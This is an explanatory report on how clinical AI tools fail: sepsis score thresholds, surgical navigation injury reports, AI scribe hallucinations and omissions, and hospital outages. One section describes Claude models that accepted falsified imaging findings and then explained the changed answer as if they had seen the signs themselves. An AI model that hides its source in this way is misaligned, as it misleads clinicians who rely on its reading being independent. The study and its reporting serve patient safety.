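Most risk tools produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alert. For sepsis models, a low threshold catches more patients in time but overwhelms staff with false alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

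Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the best-known independent evaluation, looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

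The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Of all the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (about 7%) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported a much higher area under the curve (AUC), 0.76–0.83, than the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. AUC, a common measure for such models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

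Most of the gap came from what each side counted as a successful prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

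On the ward, this flaw leads to alerts for patients already on antibiotics. The first version's AUC also varied across external evaluations, from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version was better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82–0.92 against 0.65–0.84 for the old one. To compare the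 health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because there was no early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

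The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections that patients already have when they arrive than with infections that develop in hospital, which are more common at large referral centres such as Michigan's.

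The last row of the table shows another example of missing data. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the percentages in the other rows don't include them.

False alerts still burden staff, who would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The real figures could be somewhat worse than Wong and colleagues found, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct.

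### Use outside the intended purpose

Every authorised device has an intended use, a statement of what the tool is for and which patients it suits. The review *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) found that many manufacturers still do not publish this statement, which makes misuse more likely.

A tool can become less accurate when it is used in a different kind of hospital. Finlayson and colleagues describe a Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several hospitals. A model that predicted outcomes for patients with rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data but 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients.

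A tool that generally works in a hospital can still give wrong answers for unusual patients. Stogiannos and colleagues report that earlier brain surgery can reduce the accuracy of tools that look for bleeding on head scans, and that old fractures can confuse tools that look for new ones in the spine. The software will often return an answer for these scans in the usual format, so clinicians have to spot the risk from what they know about the patient. For example, a radiologist who sees surgical clips on a head scan has good reason to doubt the tool before reading its result.

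### The TruDi navigation system

Surgical navigation systems generally match a scan taken before the operation to the patient's head on the operating table, and then track the instrument. If the match is off by 3 millimetres, the instrument will appear 3 millimetres from its true position, and the picture will otherwise look normal. That can be enough to cause an injury in sinus surgery, where the brain, eyes and carotid arteries are close by.

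The Reuters investigation of February 2026, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted, compared reports about TruDi from before and after Acclarent added AI to it in 2021. TruDi had been on sale for about three years before the change, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports, which together describe at least 10 injuries. The fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another operation, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

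Both stroke patients have sued in Texas over operations in June 2022 and May 2023. In the first case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The second lawsuit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, also denies any causal link. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong.

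The rise in reports makes the case against the AI look stronger than it is. Acclarent describes the AI as identifying anatomy and planning a path, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system can get wrong without any AI. This doesn't rule out the AI as a cause, because a software update can disrupt other parts of a system. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to lawsuits, so they are not independent tests of the device.

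If the display was wrong, the surgeon's main clue would have been a mismatch between it and the view from the endoscope, the thin camera inside the nose. Bleeding and swelling can obscure that view, and that is when a surgeon most wants to rely on the display.

### What adverse-event reports can show

The FDA warns that reports of injuries and malfunctions often lack detail and are not enough on their own to establish blame. It removes trade secrets from the reports and sometimes receives several about the same incident.

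Nobody can calculate a rate from the reports either, because they don't record how often doctors used the device without trouble. Eight reports from 1,000 operations and 100 reports from 12,500 operations would both be a rate of 0.8%. Reuters doesn't say how many TruDi operations took place before or after the change, so the reports don't show whether the risk to each patient rose. Publicity and lawsuits may also have encouraged people to report problems they would once have ignored.

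The same caution applies to the wider count. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, which then had 1,357 entries. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The 1,401 reports include faults that had nothing to do with AI, and the count of 115 depends on what the person filing each report believed had gone wrong. For example, people filed at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, and it blamed some of the others on how data was displayed.

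The count could equally be far too low. A clinician who doesn't notice a wrong answer won't report it, so silent failures are the most likely to be missing from the FDA's files. According to one report about Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound scans, the AI was attaching labels to the wrong body parts. Someone who knew fetal anatomy could see that mistake on the screen, but a nurse would find it harder to notice that a risk score was 10 points too low.

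Regulators and hospitals can use the reports to decide where to look. Recalls are stronger evidence because a company or a regulator found a reason to act, though the fault may lie in any part of the device. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About twice the share of these recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation (43%) as for all devices that the FDA authorised under similar rules.

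## What errors do language models make in notes, summaries and advice?

A language model's sentences can be wrong in nearly as many ways as a doctor's own notes, whereas a risk score can only be too high or too low.

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, and adding a likely one. Suppose an AI scribe has drafted the words "The patient is allergic to". If the patient clearly said "penicillin", that word gets nearly all of the probability. If the answer was inaudible, the model still has to write something, and it may write a drug that often followed those words in the notes it was trained on. Further training can teach it to write "not recorded" more often, but AHRQ calls hallucinations a structural consequence of the design, because the model is built to predict likely words, not to verify facts.

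Fluent writing is no sign that a language model has the facts right. The model learns grammar, medical vocabulary and a confident tone from millions of documents, but getting a patient's allergy right may depend on a few seconds of one recording. Fluent writing can still make readers less careful. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot covering 100 admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts.

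### What the errors look like

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. None of the patients was real. The scribes' notes contained these errors, among others:

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the AI's note |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A telephone call, with no examination | An examination section describing a rash |
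| Omission | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | The advice that follows from this, but no diagnosis |
| Wrong attribution | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Plan recorded as fact | A heart tracing still to be arranged | A heart tracing done that day |

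When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, a scribe invented an aspirin allergy. In real life, this could have been fatal, because a doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

A model can also attribute a relative's illness to the patient, writing "the patient has diabetes" when the patient said "my father has diabetes". In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 38% of those who used scribes reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

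An AI scribe that works from audio alone can record the wrong side of the body. If a patient points to the right knee and says "this one", the recording doesn't show which knee it is, and the note may say "left". Adding a camera can prevent some of these errors, but *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* still found errors in 2% of the details that a scribe with a camera recorded from medication histories. The scribe wrote 160 mg for a 145 mg drug and "nil known" for the allergies of a patient who was allergic to prawns.

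Models can also accept a false premise. If a doctor asks what dose of antibiotic to give for a bacterial throat infection, although the patient's test was negative, the model may supply a dose without questioning the diagnosis. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 study in which chatbots repeated and elaborated on false medical details in the question. A simple warning in the prompt reduced the problem.

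In a later Mount Sinai study, researchers added one made-up recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of advising a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. These notes misled the models more easily than mistakes in social media conversations did. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) gives the error rate in its headline, but the researchers tested many models, so 47% is a poor guide to any one of them. Eyal Klang, who worked on the study, told HIT Consultant (2026) that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

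Finally, a model's answer can change when someone repeats the question, as in the tests for bias, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. A doctor who asks twice whether a patient can safely stop a blood thinner before surgery might get a yes and then a no, but a doctor who asks only once can't see that the answer varies.

### How often scribes make mistakes

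Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 177 of the 565 notes (31%). They used AI to search for possible errors, then told two other AI reviewers to reject every finding they reasonably could. A doctor on the research team later agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. Some errors, such as invented names and dates, would be rarer in a hospital where the scribe could see the patient's record. Excluding those errors, 25% of the notes had at least one.

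These figures depend heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers gave one of their AI reviewers a lenient instruction rather than a strict one, it confirmed 79% of suspected errors, up from 9%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error. This makes it hard to compare these results with those of other studies, such as one that AHRQ cites, in which 70% of scribes' notes contained errors.

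Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), a study from Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, reported one of the lowest rates. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They considered 44% of these hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If hallucinations fell at random, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰).

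There is less evidence from real appointments. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that a scribe had drafted for them in the summer of 2024. Fox and colleagues report that these physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, close to the 15% in Fox's own study. Among the British GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of documents, though about half of users described the errors as minor or insignificant.

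Doctors make mistakes in notes as well. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) asked 22 senior doctors to assess summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of the physicians' apparent errors may have been facts that they knew but nobody had written down. The researchers ran the test in July 2024, and newer models have since replaced those available then.

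### Why omissions are harder to catch

In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' records and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Other studies found a smaller gap. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reported omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Most of these errors had little potential for harm, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

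Checking a summary for invented statements is tedious but straightforward, because the reader can look up each statement in the record. Omissions are harder to find because there is no statement to look up, so the reader has to read the record or already know the patient to notice what is missing.

Omissions take much more work to find than inventions. In one collection of hospital stays that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE*, the notes averaged 359 sentences and the AI's discharge summaries about 36. A doctor can check for inventions by verifying the 36 sentences in the summary, but checking for omissions requires reading all 359 and deciding which ones mattered. A doctor with time to do that would hardly need the summary. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians working without help found only about half of the omissions.

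AI checkers also have difficulty noticing omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI checker pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers gave the faulty note a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. The checkers did better on omissions when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

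Omissions aren't always harder for human reviewers to catch than other errors. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. The reviewer's knowledge of the case probably makes a difference. A GP who has just seen a patient can compare the draft with a fresh memory of the conversation, but a doctor who takes over a ward on Monday may know only what the summary contains about a three-week admission.

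Stronger models still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review summaries of 25 admissions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been superseded. The summaries averaged 5.6 meaningful omissions confirmed by at least one clinician. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians judged only the ten most likely omissions that the researchers' software found in each summary. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians at a Stanford-staffed hospital unit used AI-generated text in 57% of 384 discharges, and that missing details remained the main concern.

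### A summary tool inside the hospital record

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated IP Insights, a generative tool built into Epic's record system, across a health system with seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into individual facts and flagged hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, tested it against physicians on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671.

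The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations. That is about 7 of the 60 facts in an average summary, so a clinician who read a whole summary would usually come across several. The figure depends on the detector, which agreed with physicians on 97% of the 295 facts in the test. If about 12% of those facts were hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 88%. The number of flags also doesn't show how many of the errors could have harmed a patient.

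On average, the summaries drew on only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. The tool may leave out most older notes by design. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same tool, as analysing recent data and highlighting important updates, so Yesil Science's charge of cherry-picking seems too harsh. But a reader could mistake the result for a summary of the whole record, and a bad reaction to an anaesthetic four years ago might matter more than anything that happened this week.

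The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each consisting of an earlier summary and a new version generated by the tool. Only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning. Both summaries in a pair can be accurate if they select different facts, but two doctors treating the same patient could still understand the patient's condition differently. Of the clinicians surveyed, 46% said they were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification.

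### How one error spreads

A clinician can catch an invented fact by checking it against the record, but only while the record is correct. Once someone signs a note containing the error, the error becomes part of the record. Later summaries that repeat it will match the record, so the same check will no longer catch it.

AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into their notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had medical students act out consultations in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. They tested two scribes in August 2025, and 11 of the mistakes appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. One of the scribes sometimes got the correct meaning from the original Spanish, so these errors weren't inevitable.

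In one scene, the patient mentioned poor hearing and a ringing in the ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one scribe turned that omission into a false statement by writing that the patient had "no other hearing problems". If the next summary shortened this to "hearing normal", a doctor might then choose gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing. Each step would look reasonable to the person checking it, who would have to go back three documents to find the patient's actual words.

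Epic advertises a tool that drafts documentation and prepares orders from the same conversation, so one misheard sentence could cause errors in both. The documentation and orders would then match, and a doctor might mistake that for confirmation that both are correct.

This can happen at more points with agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and use other software. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then answered again with access to a false finding, either by calling an image-analysis tool or in a message that quoted a radiologist. The table covers only the cases that the model first answered correctly.

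| Model | Correct at first | Changed to the wrong answer with the false tool | Changed to the wrong answer with the false radiologist's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The most advanced model, Opus 5, hardly ever accepted the tool's false findings, but it may have been ignoring the tool rather than judging its findings, because in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the finding was true or false. Sonnet 5 looks more resistant than it was, because in 7 of its 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding.

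The models' explanations hid the change. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After the false message, it reported overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A doctor who saw only the second explanation would think the model had found these signs in the image.

The study was a small pilot that used 20 cases instead of the planned 251, and newer Claude models have since come out. The researchers also presented the radiologist's claim in a different form from the tool's, so the experiment can't show whether the models were deferring to a human expert or to any statement in the conversation. In either case, a model could repeat a radiologist's mistake, and clinicians on the ward could take it for an independent AI reading.

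### Do models and clinicians fail on the same cases?

A reviewer adds little if they get the same cases wrong as the model. Two readers who are each right 90% of the time could both be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors were unrelated, or on 10% if they always made the same mistakes.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, urge hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt a model. Clinicians and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would count how often each was wrong. Their made-up example has 1,000 cases:

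| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases, but in 20% (15 of 75) of the cases the model gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases instead of 15. Even a clinician who reviewed the model's answers with full attention and wasn't swayed by them would miss about a fifth of its errors.

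Nobody seems to have published these four numbers for a hospital's own cases, so the real overlap is uncertain. The best evidence that Amoei and colleagues cite is a 2025 comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. The models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled the physicians' errors. That favours a human reviewer over a second AI, at least for written cases. In breast screening, however, cancers that are hard for radiologists to diagnose also tend to be hard for AI.

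The overlap can also grow when the clinician and the model work together. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of diagnosis. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 3% of cases when it answered first, and in 48% when it answered after the clinician. Doctors in trials have also followed faulty model advice. Agreement between clinician and model is much weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis when one has already seen the other's answer.

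## What happens when a tool suddenly stops working?

Besides giving wrong answers, a tool can stop working altogether, often because something it depends on has failed. For example, a model that looks for bleeding on head scans can't help a patient whose scan never reaches it, even if the model itself has no fault.

### The chain a tool depends on

The head-scan tool depends on the scanner to produce the images, the hospital's network to send it a copy, and the record system to supply the patient's details. Many vendors run their models in the cloud, on computers in a distant data centre, so the images may leave the hospital over the internet. The model analyses them, and the result goes back to the radiologist's worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read.

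A break at any point leaves the radiologist without a result, but the signs differ.

| What breaks | What happens to the tool | What staff are likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or scanner | It receives no new data | An error on the machine, a gap in the readings or the last reading |
| Hospital network | Data can't reach it, or results can't return | Many systems failing at once |
| Record system | It loses blood results and observations, and often the screen that shows its output | A failed login or an empty record |
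| Vendor's cloud | It stops, while everything else in the hospital works | A missing score or mark, perhaps with a small error message |
| Model | It crashes, or the vendor switches it off | The same as when the cloud fails |
| Display | It still produces results, but nobody sees them | A dark screen, or a normal page without the alert |

Staff usually notice a large failure sooner than a small one. If the record system goes down, everyone on the ward knows within minutes. If only the tool's connection to its vendor's cloud breaks, doctors can still order tests and read notes, and they may work all day without noticing that the tool has stopped.

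Many risk scores come from the company that supplies the hospital's record system, so one failure can remove the data, the model and the display together. Losing all three at once is bad for the service but makes the loss obvious.

### Blank screens, frozen scores and missing alerts

A blank screen is the easiest sign to interpret. The nurse knows that the score is unavailable and can assess the patient without it.

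A frozen score is more dangerous than a missing one because it looks current. Suppose a patient has a low risk score at 6 a.m. and new data stops arriving five minutes later. By noon the patient's pulse has risen from 80 to 130, but the screen still shows the morning's score. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes, as Epic's first sepsis model did, would have missed 24 updates by then. The best clue is the time of the last update, if the screen displays it. Otherwise, the nurse has to notice that the score has stayed the same despite the change in the patient's condition.

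When alerts stop, staff can easily assume that their patients are doing well. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 ward patients were deteriorating, and a patient not flagged by the working risk score had a 1.2% chance of being one of them. If the tool is down, it flags nobody, so a patient without an alert has a 5% chance (50 in 1,000). That is more than four times the risk, although the screen looks the same.

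A single nurse is unlikely to notice that the alerts have stopped. The working tool flagged 13.5% of patients, so if flags fall independently, a nurse with five patients would see none about 48% of the time (0.865⁵) even with the tool working. The chance of no flags is about 5% on a ward of 20 patients and practically zero across a hospital of 500, so someone who counts alerts for the whole hospital can spot the failure.

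A worklist can also revert to arrival order without warning. Suppose 30 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the 24th to arrive shows bleeding in the brain. A working tool would move that scan to the top. Without the tool, the radiologist reads 23 other scans first and reaches the bleed after nearly two hours. The list looks normal, because on most days the scan at the top is ordinary. A radiologist who relies on the tool to find urgent cases may be slower to look for them than one who has never had it.

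An AI scribe can fail partway through an appointment. If the recording cuts out for the last five minutes, when the doctor usually explains the treatment plan, the draft may read well but lack the plan. The doctor would see an omission in the note and might not suspect the microphone.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), published the same day. Staff had to restore systems by hand.

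Researchers later estimated the scale of the outage using remote probes of hospital services that are reachable from the public internet, such as portals where patients read their results and pages where staff log in from home. They looked for services that stopped responding around the time of the faulty update. This let them check hundreds of hospitals without waiting for any to report a problem.

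Researchers found disruptions at at least 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Of the 1,098 services involved, they judged that 239 (22%) were patient-facing, 169 (15%) were relevant to hospital operations and 58 (5%) were relevant to research. The other 632, more than half, fell into none of these groups, and some may also have mattered to patients.

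The total comes to about 1.4 disrupted services per hospital, but little of a hospital is visible from the internet. A crashed computer at a nurses' station would not be counted unless it also took down something outsiders could reach. The method can also overcount. A service may have stopped responding that morning for an unrelated reason, or because an IT team took it offline as a precaution.

The study can't show how many patients were harmed. A hospital that lost access to its scans and one whose patients couldn't book appointments online might each count as having one disrupted service. The count also misses indirect effects. The American Hospital Association reported that the outage took down some local emergency call centres, so patients could have arrived late even at a hospital whose own computers all worked.

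To measure harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients at affected and unaffected hospitals, and even a serious effect could be hard to detect. Suppose the outage raised the risk of death among emergency patients from 2.0% to 2.2%. Researchers would need about 80,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the outage was short, so it may not have affected that many.

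The researchers also did not count AI tools. Some hospitals probably lost risk scores that day, but these figures only show that hospitals depend on computers.

### Failures and attacks in 2026

Five hospitals in southwestern Ontario lost many of their systems early on Saturday, August 29, 2026, because of a fault in one platform run by their shared IT provider, TransForm. Windsor News Today's *Area hospitals hit with critical technology malfunction on the weekend* (2026) reported that the failure delayed care, including diagnostic imaging. AM800 CKLW's *Most systems back online after regional hospital outage* reported TransForm's statement that its systems had detected the problem immediately and that about 80% of the affected systems were working again by Sunday morning. Kristin Kennedy, the chief executive of two of the hospitals, said the cause was a hardware failure, not a cyberattack.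 In AM800 CKLW's *Kristin Kennedy begins dual CEO role at Windsor Regional and Erie Shores*, she put the recovery time at about 48 hours, or perhaps 72 for low-priority applications.

The same hospitals had moved their electronic records to Oracle's cloud by February and had recently begun piloting Oracle's AI agent, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *TSSO moves electronic records to Oracle cloud* (2026). None of the reports on the August failure mentions the agent, so the event is evidence of how problems with a shared platform can affect five hospitals, not of an AI tool failing.

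On Monday, October 26, a cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, where the most serious injuries are treated. The health system told people not to come to its main hospital and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics (ABC News, *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics*, 2026). Staff were told to unplug every desktop computer and take mobile devices off the hospital's Wi-Fi. Ambulances went elsewhere for about two hours (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). All facilities were fully functional by Wednesday (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026).

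The attackers claimed to have reached 36,000 systems. Hospital officials said the attack had hit only the devices that staff use, not the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). If the officials are right, the failure was mainly in getting results to staff. A risk model on a server could in principle have kept calculating scores all morning while the ward had no working computer to display them.

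A few days earlier, University Hospitals in Cleveland had disconnected from the internet after detecting unusual activity on its servers, according to News 5 Cleveland's *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted* (2026). Disconnecting can stop an attack from spreading, but it also cuts off any tool that runs in a vendor's cloud, even if the vendor's computers are working.

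A tool can still be unsafe after it comes back online. Gray (2026), in *University Hospitals says MyChart now accessible after cybersecurity incident*, reported that the Cleveland patient portal returned in early November with a warning that new test results might be slightly delayed while the hospital updated its data. If the data used for a risk score were delayed in the same way, the score would be based on an incomplete record. It would look more trustworthy than a blank screen, and staff relieved to have the system back might not think to question it.

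News reports don't mention any AI tool failing in New Mexico or Cleveland either. Nor do they mention one failing during a September outage at a small Missouri hospital, which disrupted records, imaging transfers and the routing of emergency patients, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). Any AI tool that received scans over the same connections would presumably have stopped too. Reporters may not have asked about AI tools, and a hospital that has closed its clinics has little reason to announce that its sepsis score has also stopped working.

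### How long outages last, and ECRI's warning

Many hospitals take much longer to recover than those in Ontario and New Mexico. The University of Mississippi Medical Center closed its clinics and cancelled elective procedures in February 2026 after a cyberattack took its systems offline for more than a week, according to TechTarget's *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack* (2026). In August, Hughes (2026) reported a similar closure at AnMed in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*. Luminis Health in Maryland needed about six weeks to restore all its systems after an attack in early September, according to Boteler (2026) in *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*.

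These cases made the news, so they probably overstate the length of a typical outage. But Ellen Sun, a radiologist in Boston, cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology IT outages lasted 12 hours or more. Sun also warned that radiologists who work after hours are more likely to experience an outage, as AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reported. IT departments often schedule maintenance and upgrades for those hours, when fewer staff are around to help if something goes wrong. Losing the AI's ordering of the worklist is also most dangerous then, because one doctor may be covering the whole queue.

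ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, listed unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event among its top ten health technology hazards for 2026. The term means a sudden, widespread loss of access to electronic systems and patient information, whatever the cause. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* warns that outages rarely stay within one system and that even a short one can become a prolonged safety risk if staff have not practised their downtime procedures. It attributes the growing danger partly to closer links between systems and to reliance on outside vendors, whose failures a hospital can't prevent.

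The warning is based on how outages disrupt care, not on a count of injured patients, so it doesn't show that digital darkness harms more people than other hazards do. It also concerns wide and obvious failures. A hospital that is well prepared to lose its whole record system could still have no plan for losing one AI tool while everything else works.

### An app update that shut down insulin pumps

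An outage can also begin with a routine update to software that hardly seems part of the treatment. Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 insulin pump uses software called Control-IQ to adjust insulin based on current and predicted glucose readings. Patients can view pump information and control some of the pump's functions through a phone app. On February 12, 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones.

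FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports that the insulin pump app could crash and the phone's operating system would automatically restart it. As this cycle repeated, excessive Bluetooth communication between the app and the pump drained the pump's battery. If the battery ran out, the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The patient could then develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by a lack of insulin.

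The pump shutdowns stopped automated treatment, whereas any effect of the hospital outages on AI tools is a guess. The pumps shut down because an app's crashes drained their batteries. The notice doesn't attribute the shutdowns to the dosing software.

The recall covered 85,863 devices, and by April 15 there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. That is about one injury report for every 380 devices, but as with other reports to the regulator, it isn't a reliable injury rate. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

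Tandem wrote to customers on March 26, six weeks after the release, and asked them to install version 2.7.1. Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some users' batteries kept draining too fast after that update. The company released another correction, version 2.8.2, on August 20, more than six months after the original fault.

The pump's low-battery alert was an early sign of trouble, but a patient used to a longer battery life might have expected hours left. The danger was greatest overnight. The recall notice told users to have the pump at or near full charge before going to sleep, to start charging at the first low-battery alert and to carry backup supplies for delivering insulin. A nurse looking after such a patient would need to know that the patient's phone could affect the pump.

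### Updates, withdrawals and recalls

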